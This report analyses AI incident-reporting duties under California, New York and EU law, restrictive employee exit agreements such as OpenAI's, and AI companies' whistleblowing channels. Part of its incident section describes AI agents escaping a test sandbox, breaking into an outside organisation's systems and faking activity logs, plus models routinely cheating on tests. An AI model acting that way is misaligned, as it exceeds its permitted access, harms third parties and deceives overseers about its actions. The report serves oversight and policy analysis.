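SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: death or injury because someone accessed, altered or copied a model's weights without authorisation; death or injury from loss of control of a model; and harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

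A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing certain things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

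The report is short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it was associated with the company's internal use of the model. New York asks for the same four items, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

New York's law was originally broader. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed wide obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature agreed to bring it into line with California's, and Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026. New York kept a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* counts the 72 hours from when the incident occurs, but the governor's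 office said they run from when the developer determines that one has occurred. Under Engadget's reading, a developer that discovers an incident after a week would already have missed the deadline.

California and New York both require smaller frontier developers to report incidents but do not fine them for failing to do so. California's SB 53 penalizes only companies with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York similarly requires all frontier developers to report, but officials enforce the duty against large ones. A small company that hid a fatal incident would violate SB 53 but could not be fined under it, though it could still be liable under other laws.

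The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets specific deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still report incidents under the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

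The Code also requires more than either state does. A signatory must report when it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, as ALLAI (2025) points out for infrastructure. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the report must cover the chain of events and the root cause, and the signatory must send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. Signatories must also monitor outside sources, such as press reports, for incidents involving their models. This partly removes the advantage that California's law gives a company that doesn't look for incidents.

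### A break-in that injures nobody

Suppose that in March 2027, when all three laws will be in force, a developer tests how well an agent can hack. The agent escapes the test environment, enters an outside organisation's system and reads non-public files. Nobody is injured, and the developer's engineers discover the intrusion on 10 March.

California would require a report by 25 March only if the clause on deception applies, because the other three kinds of incident involve harm that did not occur. The agent clearly deceived its developer if it falsified its activity logs to hide what it was doing, but it may not have if it only found an unguarded route to the internet.

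The developer might argue that the break-in is exempt because it happened during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took this view of the Hugging Face attack, reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exemption more narrowly, and the wording supports them. SB 53 exempts only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to get around its controls, whereas a hacking test is designed to elicit hacking.

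The hardest condition to meet is that the incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack met it, because an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries is far from causing mass casualties. SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from control among the routes to catastrophe, and a regulator could argue that the agent did both. But the regulator would still need to connect the break-in to a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That would be difficult for an agent that read some files and stopped, so the developer probably doesn't have to report the incident to California.

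California officials reached the same conclusion about Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Sixteen days later, outside researchers published evidence that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That evidence makes the deception easier to prove but does less to show a catastrophic risk, so the office could reasonably give the same answer now.

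Arnold and Llerena note that New York and California define a critical safety incident identically, so a report should be required in both states or in neither. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. If New York did require a report, the developer would have until 13 March to file it, assuming the 72 hours run from discovery.

Of the three, the EU is the most likely to require a report. The Code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach applies even if no one is injured, and a signatory that applied it would report by 15 March. But the developer could point out that the Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so the break-in might count only if it also infringed fundamental rights, for example by exposing personal data, or seriously harmed property. The developer could also point out that the Act exempts research and testing on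 models that are not yet on the market, although the Code is meant to cover incidents throughout a model's life. A cautious signatory would report anyway, because the potential fine is far larger than the cost of a report.

The organisation that the agent broke into may have a stricter duty to disclose the incident than the developer. California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, as KQED points out, but no comparable rule requires an AI developer to tell the public what its agent did.

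### Should the duties be wider?

California's legislature amended SB 53 to narrow the reporting triggers. According to a California Assembly analysis from September 2025, the amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The clause on deception survived, but the Assembly's background paper for the August 2026 hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), omitted it, summarising the law as covering only death, injury and more than $1 billion in damage.

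Arnold and Llerena argue that such triggers defeat the purpose of reporting. Officials will usually hear about mass casualties whether or not a developer files a form, so they would learn more from reports of near misses. The clause on deception is also flawed, because a developer may need a full investigation to know whether its model was deceptive or showed increased risk, and the report was supposed to bring out those facts.

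The main danger of a wider duty to report is over-reporting. METR found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, as Arnold and Llerena recount. If every such breach of a model's limits required a report, developers might file thousands, and the few that mattered would be hard to find. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks, and let officials drop a type of event once it is well understood. This would reduce the number of reports, but a developer could too easily decide that an embarrassing event would not change anyone's understanding. A simpler trigger would be unauthorised access to an outsider's system, which is much rarer than cheating on a test and which an engineer can recognise without deciding whether the model was being deceptive.

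Reports could also expose unpatched vulnerabilities if they leaked, and hackers break into government agencies. But a first report need not describe the flaw. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send only a brief notice at first, and the details later, when a fuller report would interfere with the response to the incident.

A wider duty would cost companies money. Most of it would go to monitoring agents closely enough to notice an incident and to lawyers who decide whether it qualifies, since a four-item report is cheap to write. A broad, clear trigger might reduce the legal bill. For less urgent incidents, Arnold and Llerena propose periodic reports instead of a separate filing each time.

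Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them, which would give them a reason not to look for incidents. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice. A promise of lenience would not be enough if a company could avoid the duty by monitoring less, so a reporting duty works better with a minimum standard for monitoring.

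OpenAI now supports such a standard. Its leaders had opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the company asked the state to require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. Such conduct closely matches the break-in in the example. But the passage Engadget quotes does not mention reporting, so the public would benefit only if the law also made developers disclose what they found.

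California may revise its rules. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice published on 10 November, concluded that California still needed to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

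### The White House accord and the federal bills

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these measures sets a deadline for telling the government about an incident. An auditor with good access might discover an incident that a company had kept quiet, but outsiders would benefit only if the auditor were free to tell them.

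The accord isn't legally binding, because the companies signed it voluntarily and Congress did not enact it. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that ignores the accord faces no fine under it, and a regulator cannot ask a court to enforce it. A company that falsely told the public it was following the accord might be liable under ordinary consumer-protection law, but for the false statement, not for failing to report an incident.

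By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law creating a general duty to report AI incidents. The most relevant proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a November Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

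The override provision affects which deadline a company must follow. If a federal law overrode only weaker state laws, New York's 72-hour deadline could still apply even if the federal deadline were longer. California's SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

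A Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. The two senators pressed for a vote in September, citing the year's agent break-ins (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A monitoring programme could reveal incidents that developers had not reported, but monitoring is different from requiring developers to report incidents within a fixed time.

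Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for a reporting law. Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects Democrats and outside groups want Congress to investigate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats, so they would need Republican support. Trump could also veto a bill, and in September he dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

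### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no regulator had publicly penalised a developer under these three laws for a late or missing incident report. New York's law was not yet in force, and the European Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months. California had the most time to act, but its emergency office had decided that the best-known incident of the year did not need a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

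Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company filed a report, because California keeps the reports confidential. The state's first yearly summary, due from January 2027, will combine and anonymise them, so it may not reveal which companies filed. But a total of zero would mean that no developer had treated any of the 2026 break-ins as a reportable incident.

State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which is different from penalising it for a missing report. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August, according to Axios. California's, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation soon afterwards. Bonta also has authority under a binding agreement that OpenAI signed when it restructured in 2025, which includes security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026),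 summarising a Politico article, adds that he is watching whether the wider industry complies with state laws, including those on consumer protection, data security and privacy. Those laws apply under their own conditions, so Bonta could bring a case under one of them without proving that SB 53 required a report.

The federal road safety regulator's fine against Cruise for incomplete crash reports remains the clearest precedent. That regulator had an easier task than California's regulator would, because nobody disputed that Cruise had to report the crash, and the only question was whether it had reported everything.

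## What a departing employee may be asked to sign

The law requires developers to report so few incidents that outsiders often depend on employees to learn about the rest, and contracts can keep those employees silent. Employees sign some of these contracts when they join a company and others when they leave. A company can withhold money that departing employees have already earned unless they sign.

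### What the clauses do

A confidentiality clause forbids an employee to share the company's non-public information, even after leaving. It is the most ordinary clause and probably silences the most people, since nearly everything an employee knows about an incident is internal. Beth Barnes signed OpenAI's exit agreement when she left the company. She was head of research at METR, which later examined the Hugging Face attack, when she commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), an online post that Adam Scholl co-wrote. She listed confidentiality agreements first among the pressures against criticising AI companies, and noted that a ban on criticism matters only for criticism based on public information, because confidentiality already covers everything else.

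A non-disparagement clause can restrict criticism even when it is based only on public information. OpenAI's clause covered derogatory statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and it had no end date. A former employee who thought the company's published safety plan was weak could not safely say so, although any other reader of the plan could.

The same agreement required signers to keep its terms secret "now and forever", and according to AIWI they could not acknowledge that it existed. Under such a clause, outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee is silent because they are content or because they promised not to complain. The clause also prevents new recruits from learning what they will be asked to sign when they leave.

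Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, so a critical blog post could in principle cost its author more than they owned. But OpenAI would have had to sue, and Barnes thought that suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would be totally against the company's interests.

A company can threaten to cancel an employee's vested equity or to block the employee from selling it. The second threat works because shares in a private company have no public market. Employees usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets them sell to buyers it has approved, and years may pass before one comes. Someone with $2 million of equity who is shut out of every tender offer may be unable to spend any of it.

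Some agreements make employees give up the right to whistleblower awards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays people whose information leads to a successful case. An employee who has waived the award can still report, but won't receive the payment that might make up for a lost career.

A forced arbitration clause sends disputes with the employer to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A lawsuit over a dismissal can put internal messages into the public record, but arbitration usually keeps them out. Companies can argue that arbitration is quicker and cheaper for both sides. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes these clauses as a way to keep disputes out of view and notes that pending federal bills would bar them for AI whistleblowers.

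### OpenAI's exit papers

From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, according to Scholl and his co-author. In 2019 it began tying that promise to their equity. In a separation letter, it told anyone with vested units that they would lose them unless they signed a release of claims within 60 days. A release of claims normally means giving up the right to sue, but OpenAI's also included a lifelong ban on criticising the company.

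Departing employees often had much less than 60 days. Kelsey Piper of Vox, who obtained hundreds of pages of OpenAI's documents, found two cases in which the papers expired after seven days. OpenAI refused one employee's request for another week to review them. It told another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

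One former employee consulted a lawyer and declined to sign. OpenAI then sent him new papers that instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers. Excluding him would have made his equity worth little to him in practice, while the company could still truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, also refused to sign. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth, which press estimates put at nearly $2 million. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. Because he hadn't signed, he was also free to mention the agreement, which people who had signed could not do without breaking it.

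Vox published Piper's first report on 17 May, and she later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on X. He said that the company had never taken back vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Kokotajlo had expected to forfeit his equity, and some accounts say he did, but OpenAI later told former staff in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units, whether or not their owners had signed.

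On 22 May Vox published documents that made Altman's claim of ignorance harder to accept. On incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023, his signature appeared for the company that held OpenAI's employee equity. Under these papers, departing employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The company could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and choose who could take part in tender offers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter.

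Both men had the chance to know about the threats because they signed these documents, but they may not have read the clauses, since executives sign many long documents that lawyers draft. AIWI writes that Vox reported the leaders "had been aware" of the provisions, which goes further than Vox's evidence. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

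Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, so OpenAI knew of it for some weeks before Vox published anything. He said the company had been working on a fix, but it changed its papers only after the press reports. OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign that same spring, and its records would show whether it sent any of the e-mails pressing them after the team had noticed the problem.

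### The release of former staff

OpenAI reversed its policy on 23 May. It told former employees that they would keep their vested units, removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and released former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as CNBC reported. In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee.

Outsiders then disagreed about how many people OpenAI had released. Scholl and his co-author estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but found only five who had publicly said they were released. Piper replied in the comments that the release was broad. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand told her that OpenAI had released them, and many others confirmed it. The only people she had heard of who signed after 2019 and were still bound were those with mutual agreements,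 including OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and, she thought, probably the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get an e-mail but could get a release by asking.

Piper's evidence is stronger, because there were good reasons why few people announced their release. One former employee received an email that lifted only the ban on criticism and any non-solicitation clause (usually a promise not to poach staff or customers). He was still forbidden to mention the agreement, and he had to ask OpenAI's permission before saying that it had released him.

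A court probably would not have enforced the ban. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering departing employees equity they had already earned. A forum contributor who had not seen the contracts argued in *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* that the agreement was unenforceable for this reason, and because contract law does not generally allow surprises. OpenAI could have answered that employees accepted this when they were hired, since their employment contracts said they would lose their equity if they refused to sign a general release. But agreeing to sign a release of legal claims does not obviously include agreeing to stay silent for life.

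A clause can silence people even if no court would enforce it. Barnes had legal advice that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, and she wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She thought the agreement probably still had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps her promises. She had also assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, so it may have restrained some people less than its wording suggests.

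Scholl and his co-author were especially worried about former OpenAI staff who now evaluated AI models or advised governments. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of the agreements, replied that people in such jobs already avoid criticising particular companies so they don't look partisan. This is a fair point about their public remarks, but an evaluator's employer still needs to know about any promise not to harm the company under evaluation. The secrecy clause would have made it a breach for the evaluator to tell the employer.

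### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Kokotajlo, Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

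The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
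3. To support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already granted much of the first request. A spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", but this did not commit it to the other three requests. She also pointed to its anonymous hotline, which partly met the second request, and to a new Safety and Security Committee. The Decoder noted that Altman sat on the committee, so it was not independent of management. Google did not respond to reporters' requests for comment.

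The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee could decide that the internal process had failed merely because managers had listened and disagreed, and the company could not undo a disclosure of its secrets. To address this objection, the signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They did not say who would judge whether a process was adequate, although the company and the employee would each have a stake in that judgment.

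### The complaint to the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the agency about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR, even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan's securities business agreed to pay $18 million over agreements with its clients.

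One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC under this rule in June 2024. Accounts often date the complaint to July, when their lawyers' letter to the SEC's chair became public. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the lawyers said OpenAI's agreements barred employees from reporting securities violations to the SEC and made them waive any whistleblower award. The lawyers also objected that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. If the agreements did say this, OpenAI's changes in May would not have been a complete defence, as the KBR case shows.

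The outcome of the complaint is not public. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). In August 2024, Senator Grassley, a Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements, any requests by employees to disclose information to federal authorities, and a list of SEC investigations into the company (Grassley, 2024). No reply has become public.

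The SEC does not usually announce investigations or say when it closes one without acting, so its silence does not mean that it rejected the complaint. It does normally publish its penalties, and none has appeared in more than two years, so it has probably not penalised OpenAI under the rule.

Even a successful complaint would have helped only some whistleblowers, because the rule covers reports to the SEC about securities law. It could protect an engineer who tells the agency that the company misled investors about a dangerous model, but not one who takes the same concern to a newspaper or an outside evaluator.

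### What companies ask leavers to sign now

None of the five leading American developers appears to publish its current exit agreement. Outsiders know about these agreements only from company statements, leaked contracts and former employees.

OpenAI says its standard exit papers no longer include a non-disparagement clause, and it states in its published policy on raising concerns that employees may report to government agencies. It has been vaguer about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox in 2024 that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that "we don't expect that to change", but did not promise to continue the practice. It is unclear whether the company still has the discretion that its 2023 papers gave it.

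Anthropic had similar terms in its standard severance agreements. After people began discussing them publicly in July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, that it would not enforce the old ones, and that anyone who had signed them was free to say so. AIWI reports that in January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 in its AI Safety Index for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google each scored 7.

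Google's score shows the limits of an index that relies on what companies disclose. Nine months later, in October 2026, former staff revealed that some of Google DeepMind's British contracts banned criticism of the company for life. On 21 October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC about the ban, and Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had also resigned, posted the clause. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, and he said it made no exception for legally protected disclosures. Some current staff then checked their own contracts and found the same clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

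Google partly backed down. An executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and a spokesperson said on 3 November that the clause in new hires' terms no longer applied after they left. Google did not say whether it would amend existing contracts. An executive's assurance is easier to withdraw than a signed amendment, and current staff still may not criticise the company. One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable and thought its purpose must then be "to basically intimidate people".

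Much less is known about Meta and xAI. Both scored zero in the index because they have not publicly disclosed any protection for safety whistleblowers in their agreements. A zero does not show that they ban criticism, but an employee should not assume that they allow it.

### Where confidentiality should end

A company needs confidentiality to protect its model weights, details of unpatched vulnerabilities, customer data and expensive research. The Right to Warn signatories accepted this need. Staff could hardly discuss a model's faults frankly if a colleague might publish the conversation.

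A company's need to protect its secrets does not justify stopping an employee from reporting a suspected crime to the authorities, showing the contract to a lawyer, or discussing facts that are already public. Whistleblower laws override contracts in some of these cases. The need for secrecy also does not justify a general ban on criticism, which protects the company's reputation rather than its secrets. Such a ban is easier to defend when it settles a real dispute, binds both sides, and comes with money the employee was not already owed, but even then it should leave the employee free to warn about danger.

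### Clauses to look for

An employee should check the contracts from the first day as well as the exit papers, since Google DeepMind's ban was in the first-day contracts. It is also worth asking in writing for more time and getting legal advice before signing. The last column below gives the general position in the United States unless it mentions another country. Each case depends on the wording and local law.

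| Clause | Effect | Likely to be enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Forbids sharing internal information | Yes for genuine secrets; no against reports that the law protects |
| Non-disparagement | Forbids criticism, even if it is true | Often, if the company paid something new for it; doubtful if it offered only equity already earned. In Britain, void where it would stop a legally protected disclosure |
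| Secrecy of the agreement | Hides the other restrictions | Often, for the sum paid; no against reports to the SEC |
| Company consent before reporting | Lets the company block or delay a report | No for reports to the SEC |
| Release of claims | Gives up the right to sue the company | Usually, if the company paid for it; it should not prevent a report to the authorities |
| Cancellation of vested equity | Makes earned pay depend on signing | Doubtful, but stronger if the original equity papers set the condition |
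| Exclusion from tender offers | Leaves the employee with equity that is hard to sell | Uncertain; harder to challenge if the equity papers give the company discretion |
| Liability for all damages | Threatens financial ruin for speaking | Only if the underlying ban is valid and the company can prove its loss |
| Waiver of whistleblower awards | Removes the reward for reporting | No for SEC awards |
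| Forced arbitration | Keeps disputes out of open court | Usually, unless a statute forbids it for that kind of claim |

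## Raising a concern inside the company or with an outside evaluator

A confidentiality agreement does not stop employees from raising a concern inside the company, and most whistleblowers start there. Whether the concern reaches someone who can act on it depends largely on the company's internal channels. In 2026, some AI companies began letting outside evaluators work alongside their staff. This gives employees a second place to take a concern, although the companies largely set the terms.

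### From first record to escalation

Suppose an engineer learns that her company is about to release a model without running a test that its own safety policy requires, and that her manager approved skipping it.

She should first write down what she saw: the date, the model, the missing test, who approved the omission and how she knows. She should keep this separate from what she only suspects, so that an investigator can see what to check. She should store the record on a system the company has approved. Copying confidential files to her own laptop could give the company a genuine reason to dismiss her, but she can usually keep a private list of dates and recipients that contains no secrets. Disappearing messages are a poor choice because she could not later prove that she had raised the concern, and because they can look suspicious. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say its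 leaders cited disappearing messages as a reason, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

She then has to choose whom to tell. A manager can often fix a problem the same day, but her manager is part of this one. A safety committee will understand the technical question, but its members may have approved the release. A compliance hotline or web form for reporting misconduct usually accepts anonymous reports, but the people who run it may need an expert to explain what the test was for. The board can overrule the chief executive, but it rarely meets and gets most of its information from executives. The engineer's best choice is usually the nearest person who can stop the release and had no part in the decision.

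A reporting channel fails if the people it is meant to check also run it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI for running its channels through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint. OpenAI has since updated its policy, but in a preliminary evaluation AIWI still found it unclear how separate the process was from the company's lawyers, personnel department and executives. AIWI also noted that OpenAI has not ruled out using attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients secret, to withhold an investigation's findings from a court.

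An engineer who reports a missing test without giving her name may still be identified. If only four people knew about the test, her manager could work out who reported it. A good reporting channel therefore limits who reads the original report. A careful investigator might also ask for the test records of several models, so that the request doesn't point to one team. The investigator needs a way to ask an anonymous reporter questions, usually through a website where the reporter logs in with a case number. Otherwise, the investigation may end because the report left out one essential fact.

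The company should confirm that it has received the report and later explain what it did about it. The usual standard, from the EU's whistleblower directive, is seven days for the confirmation and three months for the explanation. Three months is too long if the model comes out next week, so the engineer should state the release date and ask for a decision before then. The company may answer that she is wrong, for instance because a better test has replaced the old one, and that is a proper answer if it gives reasons she can check. If the company doesn't answer, she can't tell whether anyone investigated, and she is more likely to go outside the company.

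If the deadline passes, or the reply comes from the manager she complained about, she should send the same record, with the date of her first report, to the next recipient. Escalation matters even when nobody acts in bad faith. At OpenAI, for example, news of the agents' message board reached the on-call staff but not the leaders responsible for incidents. A board of directors also needs regular figures on how many reports came in, how many remain open and for how long, because one complaint rarely reveals a pattern.

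### The anonymous channel that California requires

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has broken SB 53, or that its work exposes the public to a specific and serious danger of catastrophe. If the engineer has such a job, her concern could qualify, because SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks.

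The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Illinois's SB 315 also requires an anonymous channel and monthly updates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

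These rules deal with several of the common failures, but only for the most serious concerns. How a company handles a concern about a smaller risk, or one raised by an engineer in another kind of job, depends on its own policy.

### How the companies' policies compare

When AIWI began asking AI companies in 2025 to publish their whistleblowing policies, five of the six companies it targeted had not done so, according to the campaign's announcement, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit papers, and Anthropic has since published one. AIWI rates companies on how open they are about their whistleblowing systems, not on how good those systems are.

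The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, does grade quality. Its July 2026 index marks each company out of 10 on 29 criteria, using company documents and survey answers. The table shows the criteria that matter most to someone with a concern.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Yes | No, only Google's code of conduct | In part | No |
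| Anonymous contact in both directions | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent recipient | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Separate route for complaints about top executives | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmation within seven days | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Figures on how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting that the company deceived evaluators, regulators or the public | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
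| Protection for reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all 29 points | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

A zero often means only that the institute found no information, as with its grades for exit agreements. OpenAI, for example, has an anonymous hotline and may well be able to exchange messages with the people who use it.

The averages for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are too close to rank the companies, but the companies differ widely on individual measures. At OpenAI, the engineer would know when to expect a reply. At Anthropic, she could stay anonymous and still answer an investigator's questions, but the institute found no separate route for a complaint about the chief executive. Anthropic scored zero for feedback, but SB 53 still requires it to send monthly updates.

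Google's grades need the most caution because they rest largely on its survey answers, which outsiders cannot check against a published policy. The institute raised Google's mark from 7 to 9 on whether it states that its agreements cannot prevent reports about safety. Three months later, the ban on criticism in some of DeepMind's British contracts came to light.

Meta told the institute that it was developing a procedure under which all reports of AI risks would ultimately go to its internal governance function, its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. They have the authority to act, but the chief AI officer would receive even a report accusing that officer of rushing a release. SB 53 would require Meta to leave the officer out when it shares such a report, if the concern is serious enough for the law to cover. The institute also said that Meta's policy was reasonable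 but that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

xAI's marks come from its answers to the institute's previous survey, since it did not complete the 2026 one. It has said that staff can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies, which would not help an engineer who wanted to stop a release before the threat became imminent.

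Some companies describe their systems more favourably than these marks suggest. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), some said their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. If this is true in practice, it removes one of the main weaknesses of an internal channel, but outsiders would need to see an executive investigated to know whether it is.

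### Evidence from other industries

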